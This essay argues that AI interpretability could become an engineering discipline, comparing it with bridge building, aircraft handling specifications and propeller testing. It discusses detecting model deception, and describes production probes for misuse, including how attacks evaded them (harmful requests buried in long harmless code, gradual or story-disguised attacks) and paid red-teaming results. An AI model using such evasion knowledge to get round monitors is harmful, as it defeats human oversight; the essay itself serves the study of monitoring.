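# What would turn AI interpretability from a craft into an engineering discipline

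## What separates an engineering discipline from a craft?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights gradually until the network does well on examples, so its makers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing looks only at outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain behaviour by identifying a model's internal parts and their causal roles.

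Many researchers hope to use such explanations to catch faults that testing misses, like deception. For that they need methods that work reliably when other people use them, and this is roughly what separates engineering from craft. A craft depends on the skill of individuals and is taught mainly by example. In an engineering discipline, ordinary trained people get predictable results from recorded, shared knowledge. Bridge building went from craft to engineering over centuries and aircraft design over a few decades, and historians have studied both changes closely enough to show which kinds of knowledge accumulated.

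### What interpretability researchers do

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer takes in numbers from the layer below and computes new ones, called activations. The activations for a single word at a single layer form a list, often with thousands of entries. Most interpretability work consists of recording these lists, describing them in other terms, or changing them to see what happens.

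A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the past tense. She runs a thousand sentences through the model, records the activations *a* at one layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the others. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the information is present at that layer. The model may still not use it, so Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

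Individual activations are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, where each feature is a pattern of activations taken to stand for one concept. It approximates the activations *a* by *f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where each *d* is a feature's fixed direction and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current word. Training penalises errors in the approximation and pushes most of the strengths to zero. On the word "bank" in a story about a canoe trip, a good autoencoder might switch on a feature for rivers and leave the one for finance off.

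Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run to measure that activation's effect on the output. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on the same phrase about the Colosseum. In the Eiffel Tower run, she then replaces the activations for the landmark's name at one layer with those from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the location. If the answer is still Paris, the model may store the location elsewhere or have a second copy.

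Circuit tracing follows these influences from input to output and maps them as a circuit, a set of connected components claimed to carry out one behaviour. For the question "What is the capital of the country that uses the yen?", a researcher would look for a path from a yen feature to a Japan feature to the answer Tokyo, then suppress the Japan feature to check that the model no longer answers Tokyo.

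Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find a direction for politeness, a researcher can average the activations over polite replies and subtract the average over rude ones. She then adds the difference to the activations while the model writes something new. If the direction is good, the text becomes more polite, but adding too much of it may make the text incoherent.

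### From craft through commerce

In "Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software" (1990), Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an influential account of how engineering fields come about. The term "software engineer" had spread after a 1968 NATO conference, more as a rallying cry than a description. Shaw looked at how older fields had become engineering disciplines to judge whether programmers had earned the name.

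Her path has three stages. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition and brute force. They waste material, pass on what they know casually, and make things mostly for use rather than for sale. As demand grows, production becomes commercial. Skilled craftsmen follow established procedures, train others in them, and watch costs because they now have to sell what they make. Production raises problems that trial and error cannot solve cheaply, and a science develops around them. Professional engineering begins when that science is applied in practice. Educated practitioners can then calculate how a design will behave before anyone builds it, which lets them attempt designs that have no precedent.

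Shaw uses bridges as the worked example in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, the slides of a later talk. Roman builders learned from failure and repair and used no mathematics to set the size or shape of a bridge, yet their construction methods lasted into the nineteenth century. Renaissance and early industrial builders had rules of thumb about proportions; one fifteenth-century rule set a dimension of the bridge at a quarter of its height. Shaw dates good theories of forces and of the strength of materials to around 1700, tables of the properties of materials to around 1750, and the formal analysis of a whole bridge structure only to around 1850. She says engineering lets "ordinary people do things that formerly required virtuosos". A fairly literal case is the software that Pennsylvania's transport department now requires designers of simple bridges to use, which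 takes a span of 18 to 200 feet from the statement of the problem to the finished drawings.

Shaw judges that the hardest problem for the early theorists of structures was finding the right basic concepts, such as force. Interpretability researchers work with "feature" and "circuit", but it is not obvious that these are the right concepts for their field, and they may later be replaced. Shaw also amends the common definition of engineering as the application of *scientific* knowledge to practical problems, replacing *scientific* with *codified*, which means written down in a form others can apply. Under this definition, a field such as interpretability could do engineering with tables and tested procedures before it has a theory.

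Shaw also lists four marks of an engineering discipline, according to InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a news report on one of her talks. Limited time, knowledge and money force practitioners into trade-offs. The best codified knowledge, preferably science, shapes their decisions. Reference materials make past experience available to them. They can predict the properties of the finished product by analysing its design. In 2015 she judged that software did not yet qualify. Decades of work on development methods had produced ways of managing projects, which belong to the commercial stage, but not the codified technical knowledge that engineering needs.

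Part of a field can become predictable while most of it remains a craft, as happened in software, so a single label doesn't describe the whole field. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) reported on a five-level scale that the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US military, used to grade how predictably programming teams worked. Of 261 organisations rated, about three quarters were at the bottom level, with no formal process and no measurements of their work. Two groups had reached the top level, including the one that wrote the on-board software for the space shuttle. That group could reliably predict how many bugs would turn up in each new version, at a time when nine in ten American programmers did not count the errors they found. Gibbs also reported that a research innovation usually took 18 years to become standard programming technique, close to the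 15 to 20 years in Shaw's slides. Sparse autoencoders reached models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024. AI research moves much faster than programming practice did in the 1980s, but a tool that recent would still be considered new in any of the older fields.

Interpretability only partly fits Shaw's stages. It began as a craft by almost any standard. In the history that Barez and colleagues give, researchers in the mid-2010s went through individual neurons by hand, found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line, and reported what they saw. Probes then made the search more systematic, and between about 2016 and 2019 researchers used them to build a large catalogue of information present in activations. Codification has begun too, since the survey includes worked code that reproduces key findings and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims. Shaw's middle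 stage fits less well. Bridge builders had customers, and people noticed when a bridge fell down, whereas interpretability grew up in research communities, where for most of its history a wrong explanation did little harm to anyone.

### What engineers know

Shaw describes how a craft becomes an engineering discipline. The standard work on what engineers know is Walter Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Vincenti spent seventeen years as a research engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a US government agency, before he became a professor at Stanford and later a historian. His book consists mainly of five case studies from American aeronautics between 1908 and 1953: the shaping of wings, the handling qualities that pilots want, a method of calculating with fluid flows, the testing of propellers, and rivets that sit flush with an aircraft's skin.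 He chose everyday problems because historians had neglected them in favour of the great inventions.

Vincenti's main claim is that engineers produce knowledge of their own. Technology may apply science, he wrote, but it is "not the same as or entirely applied science". *What Engineers Know* (Pitt, 2001) treats this line as the centre of Vincenti's book. Part of the argument is that defining technology as applied science can't account for the pyramids or the Roman roads, which people built without any science to apply. Vincenti also listed seven activities through which engineers gain new knowledge, and only one of them is transfer from science. The other six are invention, theoretical engineering research, experimental engineering research, design practice, production, and direct trial.

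In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti described how the railway from London to the Dublin ferries had to cross the Menai Strait in Wales in the late 1840s. British engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of the Royal Navy's ships. Robert Stephenson, the railway's chief engineer, proposed running the trains inside two enormous wrought-iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet. No theory covered such a beam. Stephenson and his colleagues ran tests and found that the main danger was buckling of the thin plates in the upper part, where the load compressed them, a problem nobody had studied before. The Britannia Bridge stood, but it used too much iron and was poorly ventilated, and engineers built only a few more like it. Designers of cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft used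 what the team had learned about thin-walled structures. Interpretability tools may also go out of fashion, but what researchers learn in building them can remain useful if they record it.

Vincenti drew his categories from aeronautics alone, which de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, counts as a limitation. De Vries's own case is from chip making. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at Philips, heated a piece of silicon under a layer of silicon nitride, hoping oxide would grow beneath it. Oxide grew only on the uncovered back. Kooi saw at once that he could use the nitride as a mask and grow oxide exactly where he wanted it, which would give flatter and better insulated circuits. Years of problems followed. The acid that removed the nitride also dissolved the oxide, until he remembered a lead compound from an earlier experiment that solved the problem. Cracks appeared in the corners,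 and a thin extra layer of oxide fixed them. Kooi's work relied on solid-state physics, but he did not get the fixes from it. The case at least suggests that Vincenti's main claim holds in a field with far more science to draw on than Stephenson had.

Pitt goes further and argues that engineering knowledge is *more* reliable than scientific knowledge. Scientists give up a theory when it fails, and with it much of what they thought they knew, whereas a handbook of stress calculations works anywhere "as long as you factor in the appropriate contingencies". Engineers can do that only if they know what the contingencies are. In 1847, while Stephenson was working on the Menai crossing, his cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed under a train. Engineers were familiar with iron girders by then, but they still did not know where the safe range ended. Recorded knowledge is only as good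 as the record of the conditions under which it holds. In interpretability, those conditions include the model, the layer and the kind of text.

Vincenti sorted what aircraft designers know into six categories. The table illustrates each category with aircraft examples, and the last column proposes an equivalent for designing interpretability tools. Each proposed equivalent may or may not exist yet.

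| Category | In aircraft design | Possible counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts: how a device works, and the form it normally takes | A fixed wing provides lift while an engine provides thrust; the tail normally sits at the back | The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations; the usual layout of a sparse autoencoder |
| Criteria and specifications: what counts as good, and how much of it a design must have | Limits on the force a pilot needs to move the controls | A maximum false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) for a probe that looks for deception |
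| Theoretical tools: mathematics, theories and concepts to reason with | Control-volume analysis, which works out forces from the flow into and out of an imagined box | Linear algebra; the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has neurons |
| Quantitative data: measurements, and values to aim for | Measured performance of propellers across many shapes | Measured accuracy of probes by model, layer and amount of training data |
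| Practical considerations: lessons from making and using the device | Which metal sheets are too thin to cut a recess for a flush rivet | Which layers usually repay probing |
| Design instrumentalities: ways of going about the work | Splitting the aeroplane into wing, fuselage and landing gear, then splitting the wing problem again | A sense of which explanation to test first, and of when a result looks too neat |

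The rows differ in how easily people can pass their contents on to others. A table of measurements can be copied and sent to anyone. Much of the last two rows is tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot fully write down, like the feel that riveters acquired for how hard to press. A discipline can come to depend less on tacit knowledge, but it never gets rid of it.

A recent objection is that Vincenti's list has no proper category for methods. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues define a method as a specification of how to achieve a specified result, with an explicit series of steps at its core. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers estimate how likely and how bad each possible failure of a design is, and work out how anyone would notice it. Engineers spend much of their training on such procedures. Stacey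 and colleagues try the likeliest categories and find that none fits, so they conclude that methods need their own. A theoretical tool is separate from the guidance on when and how to use it. Practical considerations concern what the design should be like and cover little about how to do the work. Design instrumentalities look more promising, but Vincenti treated that category as a catch-all and filled it with very general habits of thought.

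In Vincenti's defense, he did mention "structured procedures" under design instrumentalities, and his engineers worked before companies and regulators began to prescribe formal methods on today's scale. He may have underemphasized methods rather than overlooked them. That emphasis matters for interpretability because the field has more methods than anything else, including probing, patching, tracing and steering, and would get no credit for them if judged by Vincenti's six categories alone. The table therefore needs a seventh row for methods, which interpretability would fill more easily than some of the others.

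A field can have a full set of methods and still misapply them. Stacey and colleagues note that the people who devise a method can't control where others use it. Their example is Six Sigma, a set of techniques for reducing variation in manufacturing, which companies went on to apply to product development, where much of what matters is hard to measure. One of them watched a firm measure the distances between desks to work out who might be talking to whom. Some design researchers therefore want every description of a method to include the problems and circumstances it suits. Instructions for training a probe become engineering knowledge in the fuller sense when they also specify the models on which the probe will fail.

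### Instruments and models

"Engineering" in AI interpretability can mean two things. One is making interpretability tools with a known range and a known error, like pressure gauges. The other is using those tools to build AI models, as an aircraft company uses a wind tunnel to choose the shape of a wing.

Either could advance without the other. In the Invention & Technology interview, Vincenti recalled a flawed instrument from his own career, a type of wind tunnel from the early space age. It used a powerful spark to heat gas and blow it out at enormous speed, to imitate a spacecraft's return through the atmosphere. The spark also tore material off the chamber walls, so the stream that reached the test object was partly dust and foreign gas. Nobody could fix this. Work on the tunnel trained good students and prompted useful theory, but interest in it as an instrument faded. Similarly, some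 of the features a sparse autoencoder yields can come from its own training rather than from the model under study. In the other direction, developers might learn to build dependable models through outside testing alone, without using even perfectly calibrated probes.

The comparison with bridges and aircraft applies mainly to the instruments, which are what the table describes. A probe or an autoencoder can have specifications, data and rules of thumb whatever happens to the models. Those instruments are tested by their use in building models. A pressure gauge has passed this kind of test when an operator who has never met its maker rightly shuts a valve because of the reading.

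## How does a vague need become a specification, and does interpretability have any?

A specification is a measurable requirement that a device or method must meet, such as the largest error allowed in a pressure gauge. Customers rarely start with one. When the Wright brothers tried to sell an aeroplane to the US government, the machine had to be simple enough for "intelligent men to become proficient in its use within a reasonable length of time". Harper and Cooper remark in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* (1984) that this vagueness led to arguments between buyers and sellers that recurred for many years. By 1943, fighter designers had a numerical requirement that the pull on the stick in a tight turn should rise by less than 6 pounds for each g of acceleration.

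### Learning what to measure

People first had to agree on what they wanted. An aeroplane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot touching the controls. A very stable aircraft is hard to manoeuvre, though, and people can control unstable vehicles, as children do when they ride bicycles. Vincenti traced the argument over stability in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*. The Curtiss Jenny was unstable, and thousands of pilots learned to fly in it. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, an engineer and a test pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) wrote that a pilot generally "does not know a stable from an unstable machine". By 1935 almost everyone in the field wanted some stability, mainly because flights had become longer and more tiring, and pilots often flew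 blind on instruments and needed a hand free for the radio. They agreed that an aircraft should be stable but not too stable, though nobody could say how stable it should be.

Theory did not supply the figure. Early in the twentieth century G. H. Bryan, a British mathematician, had worked out how an aircraft moves after a disturbance. His equations give two kinds of up-and-down oscillation. In the slow kind, which engineers call the phugoid, the aircraft gently climbs and loses speed, then descends and regains it. One cycle takes about 50 seconds at 200 miles an hour. A cycle of the fast kind takes a few seconds at most. Bryan's equations did not include a pilot, so they could not show which of these motions a pilot would mind.

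Edward Warner, a consultant to the Douglas company on its DC-4 airliner, made the first American attempt to write requirements, according to *Journey in Aeronautical Research* (Phillips, 1998), the memoir of an engineer who joined the NACA while the work was under way. Warner asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they wanted from an aircraft and how to test for it, then asked the NACA to help. According to *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soulé, 1940), the NACA staff turned Warner's survey into a schedule of items to measure, giving preference to those they could record with instruments they already had or could easily build.

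They tried the schedule in 1937 on a Stinson, a five-seat, single-engine aircraft. They had no instrument that could record how hard the pilot pushed on this aircraft's controls, so they borrowed a brake-pedal gauge made for cars and built a similar device for the control wheel. They also filmed the ordinary instrument panel, hoping that people without NACA equipment could run the same tests. Even with the fastest commercial film, they could not read the stopwatch, partly because its hands were too thin.

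One provisional limit required each cycle of the slow oscillation to last at least 40 seconds and the motion to shrink to a fifth of its size within four cycles. The Stinson failed the 40-second limit at every speed up to about 140 miles an hour. Soulé admitted that most of the numbers were unreliable, because nobody had enough data on what pilots found satisfactory. The oscillation limit had a worse problem, which was that it restricted the wrong variable.

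### Sixteen aircraft and a number

Robert Gilruth ran the larger programme that followed. Phillips, who worked under him, describes the method. Technicians fitted each aircraft with instruments that recorded the positions of the controls, the forces on them, and the aircraft's speed, altitude, rotation and acceleration. An experienced test pilot flew a fixed set of manoeuvres, and the engineers then compared the records with the pilot's opinion. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 aircraft, ranging from light planes to a Boeing bomber with a 150-foot wingspan.

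Comparing a variety of aircraft helped designers decide which quantities to limit. If a quantity differed greatly between two aircraft and pilots liked both, designers could probably ignore it. If pilots' opinions turned from good to bad around a particular value, that value was a candidate for a limit.

*Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Gilruth, 1943) set no limit on the slow oscillation, because tests had found no correlation between its characteristics and how well pilots could fly the aircraft. The motion was so slow that pilots corrected it in the normal course of flying. Aeronautical researchers had worried about it for a quarter of a century. Vincenti called this an example of "how preconceived, uncritical use of mathematical theory can mislead in practice", in a passage reproduced on *eng qua eng*, an online collection of writing about engineering.

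One of the quantities that survived was stick force per g. When a pilot pulls out of a dive or turns tightly, the aircraft accelerates at right angles to its path and everyone on board feels heavier. Engineers measure this acceleration in g, with level flight at 1 g. Stick force per g is the extra pull on the stick divided by the extra acceleration it produces:

*stick force per g = (change in pull, in pounds) ÷ (change in acceleration, in g)*

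If a pilot has to pull with 20 pounds to go from 1 g to 5 g, the aircraft has a stick force of 5 pounds per g. Gilruth's upper limit was 6 pounds per g for fighters and other light aircraft, because pilots called anything above that heavy. For transports and heavy bombers, which don't have to manoeuvre continually, it was 50. To keep pilots from breaking the aircraft by accident, he also required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure could safely take. For a fighter built for 9 g, that meant a minimum of roughly 4 pounds per g, so its designer had to keep the stick force between about 4 and 6.

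In a postwar paper, Phillips explains why this quantity was convenient to specify. On conventional aircraft it hardly varies with speed, so one number covers most of the flying. Designers could also estimate control forces in advance from the aircraft's dimensions or wind-tunnel tests, usually without solving the full equations of motion. These estimates were less certain than those of control positions, but they gave designers a target before the first flight.

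Gilruth set his other limits in various ways. The fast oscillation had to disappear within one cycle, because gusts set it off and it could produce dangerous accelerations in a high-speed dive. Landing could require at most 35 pounds of force on a stick or 50 on a wheel, which was 80% of what a pilot could apply with one hand. He gave his reasons for each requirement and usually advised on which design features affected it. He expected the requirements to be revised, and these explanations made that easier. The US Navy and the Army Air Forces issued their own specifications in 1942 and 1943. By the time of Phillips's post-war paper, the NACA had tested about 75 aircraft.

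### Seven steps, and a scale for opinions

Vincenti devoted a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* to this history and broke the learning process into seven steps:

1. Engineers become familiar with the vehicle and recognise that there is a problem.
2. They identify the basic variables and work out concepts and criteria.
3. They develop instruments and flying techniques for taking measurements in the air.
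4. Pilots form and refine their opinions about which qualities are desirable.
5. Researchers combine the variables, the instruments and the opinions into a deliberate plan of research.
6. They measure a cross-section of aircraft.
7. They assess the measurements in the light of pilots' opinions and arrive at general specifications.

The steps overlapped a good deal. Soulé wrote that the NACA was choosing variables, developing instruments and collecting data on existing aircraft at the same time.

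Pilots' opinions needed as much development as the instruments did. Robert Harper and George Cooper describe a test pilot who hid his notes from the engineers and told them only what he thought would fix the problem. In a 1936 NACA report, pilots graded the "stiffness" of eight aircraft on a common scale from A to D. Cooper's 1957 rating scale was the first to be widely used, and in 1969 he and Harper published the final version, now known as the Cooper-Harper scale. A pilot performs a set task, answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable and whether the workload is tolerable, and arrives at a rating from 1 (the best) to 10. A 1969 US military specification used the scale to define levels of flying quality.

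Engineers could not just measure how accurately a pilot performed the task, because pilots adapt. A good pilot may land a bad aircraft about as well as a good one, but has to work much harder. Harper and Cooper also describe experiments in which engineers made an aircraft respond faster and faster to the controls, expecting that faster would always be better. Past a certain point, pilots complained that the aircraft oscillated when they tracked a target. The aircraft was well damped on its own, so the oscillation came from the pilot and the aircraft together.

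### Who plays the pilot?

"Detect deception" is about as precise as the Wrights' requirement, and public targets such as Anthropic's for 2027 are not much more precise. A chatbot may say something false because it is mistaken, playing a villain in a story, or trying to mislead the user. A deception detector should respond only in the last case.

The natural counterpart of the pilot is whoever has to act on the alarm, such as a reviewer who decides whether to stop a conversation. Reviewers can tell engineers how many false alarms they can tolerate. They are less useful for deciding which alarms are false, because a reviewer who finds a reply honest may have been fooled by it, while a pilot's judgment that a stick is heavy is enough to establish that it is. The labels for true and false alarms therefore have to come from elsewhere, probably from staged cases in which researchers know what the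 model is hiding because they arranged it, though deception that a model develops on its own may look different inside the network.

The variable is less of a problem. A probe gives a score, and its users choose a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The score has no fixed meaning, so a usable specification has to state the error rates at that threshold. It also has to cover the inputs and the cost. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

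| Item | Possible requirement for a deception detector | What is hard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | The model asserts what it represents as false, in order to mislead the user | Telling this apart from mistakes and fiction |
| Detection rate | At least 90% of deceptive replies | Finding enough real examples to test on |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.1% of honest replies | Covering the great variety of honest replies |
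| Range of inputs | One named model; conversations of up to 100,000 words in listed languages | Errors may rise sharply outside the tested range |
| Cost | At most 1% more computing per conversation | A cheap detector may be a weaker one |

A 0.1% false-positive rate looks strict, but it can be far too loose if the target is rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches nine of the ten. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000 conversations. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

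*9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%*

Reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm will need about 84 hours a day to find nine harmful conversations. Even a 100% detection rate would only raise the share of real alarms to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in roughly 110,000 harmless conversations.

A second check is often more practical. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain each day, which one person could review in a morning. This works only if the two checks' errors are fairly independent. If the second check flags the same harmless conversations as the first, it removes very few false alarms.

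### Probes in production

Two AI companies published detailed accounts of such detectors in January 2026. Both detectors look for misuse by the user, not deception by the model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. The researchers had to decide how much each kind of error matters. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses because real attacks are very rare, and the worked example uses the same arithmetic. The researchers then chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples.

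Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores over the whole prompt. If someone puts a short harmful request in front of 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average barely changes, and this probe missed 99% of such attacks. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. For further tests, the researchers selected a design that takes a weighted average of the scores in a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

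The table compares the averaging probe and the selected probe with a black-box baseline, a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The baseline is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to read and judge each prompt.

| Type of input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
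| Questions about computer security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Long conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
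| Attacks disguised as stories by another AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

No single number describes the selected probe's performance. Quoting only its 2.4% miss rate on known tricks would badly mislead a buyer whose attackers write stories. In the million-conversation example, its 0.7% false-positive rate on ordinary requests would mean about 7,000 false alarms a day if it held for all traffic.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe uses. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

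Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every conversation as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its replies. When the score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier, a smaller language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The final score combines both scores in nearly equal parts. The errors of a second check need to be independent of the first's, and earlier experiments had shown that a probe and a separate classifier come closer to this than two separate classifiers do.

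The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any real attacks, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic. An earlier generation of the classifiers had refused 0.38%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation the researchers had needed when a full-sized classifier checked every conversation. A version with two language-model classifiers and no probe flagged slightly less traffic, 0.036%, but used eight times as much computation and was easier to break.

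Cunningham and colleagues tested the finished system by paying people to break it and counting the successes, much as safe makers rate a safe by how long a burglar needs to open it. They give no detection rate. Attackers choose their inputs and change them when they fail, so there is no fixed set of attacks from which to calculate one. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, a method that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

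These accounts contain much of what a specification needs, including a narrow target, error rates, a range of inputs and a cost. Anthropic's researchers even fixed a limit before testing how well the classifiers they were comparing resisted attack, setting each one to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. But each company chose its own limits and tests, whereas Gilruth's 6 pounds per g applied to any manufacturer's fighter. Google's weighted error rate can't be compared with Anthropic's count of break-ins, and a third company would not learn from either what counts as good enough.

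### Why explanations have no limits yet

Both detectors are interpretability tools because they work on activations, but neither explains anything. The people who run them need to know how often the probe is wrong, but not what it responds to, which makes a detector much easier to specify. Experts can label requests as attacks or harmless questions, though they disagree on some borderline cases, and then anyone can count the detector's errors. The company also loses money every day when false alarms turn away customers and slow classifiers add to the computing bill. A language model can do the same job by reading the text, which gives a probe an error rate and a price to beat. Misuse detection has reached something like the commercial stage in Shaw's account, in which producers have to watch their costs.

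The customer for an explanation is less clear. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit makes a model refuse harmless medical questions. A sentence about the circuit may satisfy a curious reader, but an engineer who has to stop the refusals needs to know which component to change and what else the change will affect. Gilruth set different limits for fighters and bombers, and explanations will probably need different limits for different uses.

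Researchers also cannot look up the true reason why a large model refused a question, so they have to test explanations indirectly, for instance by using them to make predictions. A specification might require that an engineer who did not write the explanation study it for an hour and then correctly predict the effects of at least 45 out of 50 changes to the model's activations. It should also require that the engineer score clearly better than a colleague who has seen only the model's inputs and outputs. These numbers are as arbitrary as Soulé's 40 seconds. To get better ones, researchers would have to study explanations the way the NACA studied aircraft, by collecting a varied set, measuring everything that might matter, giving them to people with real work to do, and keeping the measures that correlate with success in that work.

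This may rule out some measures that are popular now. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the activations. Like the period of the slow oscillation, that accuracy is easy to calculate and follows naturally from the mathematics, but it may or may not matter to an engineer with a fault to fix. Skilled users could also hide the faults of a poor explanation by filling the gaps from their own knowledge of the model, as good pilots hide the faults of a poor aircraft. A test should therefore record how long people took and how much they had to work out for themselves, as well as whether they got the right answer.

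## What measurements can a practitioner look up?

Engineers need to choose a design that will meet their specification. Building and testing every candidate is slow, so they keep tables and charts of how earlier designs performed. They can fill these tables through parameter variation, which means systematically changing the design variables and measuring performance, with or without a theory. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* describes how Smeaton used parameter variation on waterwheels and windmills in the eighteenth century to test hypotheses and work out general maxims, as well as to find the best design.

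William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford, applied it to aircraft propellers. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that they tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 under a $4,000 contract with the NACA, and that aircraft engineers used their data for many years. Vincenti made the work one of his five case studies.

### Forty-eight wooden propellers

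A propeller has to suit both an engine and an aircraft. The engine runs below its best speed if the blades take too much power and runs too fast if they take too little. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 models, which he and Lesley tested in 1917. The set contains every combination of the values in the table (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48).

| Property of the blades | Values |
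|---|---|
| Pitch, the distance one turn would carry the propeller if it moved like a screw through wood, divided by the diameter | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | Uniform or varying |
| Average width, as a share of the propeller's radius | 15% or 20% |
| Outline | Nearly straight or curved and tapering |
| Face that pushes on the air | Flat or hollow |

Each model was 3 feet across and carved by hand from sugar pine. A fan drew air past it through a tunnel of varnished cotton sheeting on a wooden frame, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour. To measure the turning effort, the operators moved an electrical contact around the drive shaft until a telephone receiver clicked, which showed how far a spring in the shaft had twisted. They recalibrated the spring every day.

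With this grid, Durand could compare pairs of propellers that differed in only one property. Efficiency generally rose with pitch, and narrow blades and flat faces were usually more efficient than wide blades and hollow faces. Hollow-faced blades took 11% to 35% more power than flat ones. A designer could find the exceptions on the charts.

### How to read a propeller chart

Durand plotted his results against the advance ratio, the distance an aircraft moves forward during one turn of the propeller, measured in propeller diameters:

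*J = V/(nD)*

Here *V* is the aircraft's speed, *n* is the number of turns per second and *D* is the diameter. For a given propeller, *J* determines the angle at which the blades meet the air. Durand's coefficients for thrust and power differed slightly from the ones that Crowley and Mixson (1928), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, used a decade later:

*C_T = T/(ρn²D⁴)* and *C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵)*

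*T* is the thrust, *P* is the power the propeller takes from the engine, and *ρ* is the density of the air. Efficiency is the share of that power that goes into pulling the aircraft forward, which is thrust times speed divided by power. Substituting the coefficients gives

*efficiency = TV/P = J × C_T/C_P*

These are some of the values that Crowley and Mixson tabulated for a wooden propeller 8 feet 2 inches across:

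| *J* | *C_T* | *C_P* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0829 | 0.0607 | 0.546 |
| 0.60 | 0.0590 | 0.0538 | 0.660 |
| 0.70 | 0.0459 | 0.0478 | 0.674 |
| 0.80 | 0.0316 | 0.0402 | 0.627 |

Suppose an aircraft with this propeller flies at 117 miles an hour, or 171.5 feet per second, and the engine turns the propeller 30 times a second. Then *J* is 171.5 ÷ (30 × 8.17), or 0.70. From that row, the efficiency is 0.70 × 0.0459 ÷ 0.0478, or about 0.67. At sea-level air density, the coefficients give a thrust of about 437 pounds and a power of about 203 horsepower. If the engine can supply only 180 horsepower at that speed, the propeller will not reach 30 turns a second, and the designer should try one with less pitch or a smaller diameter.

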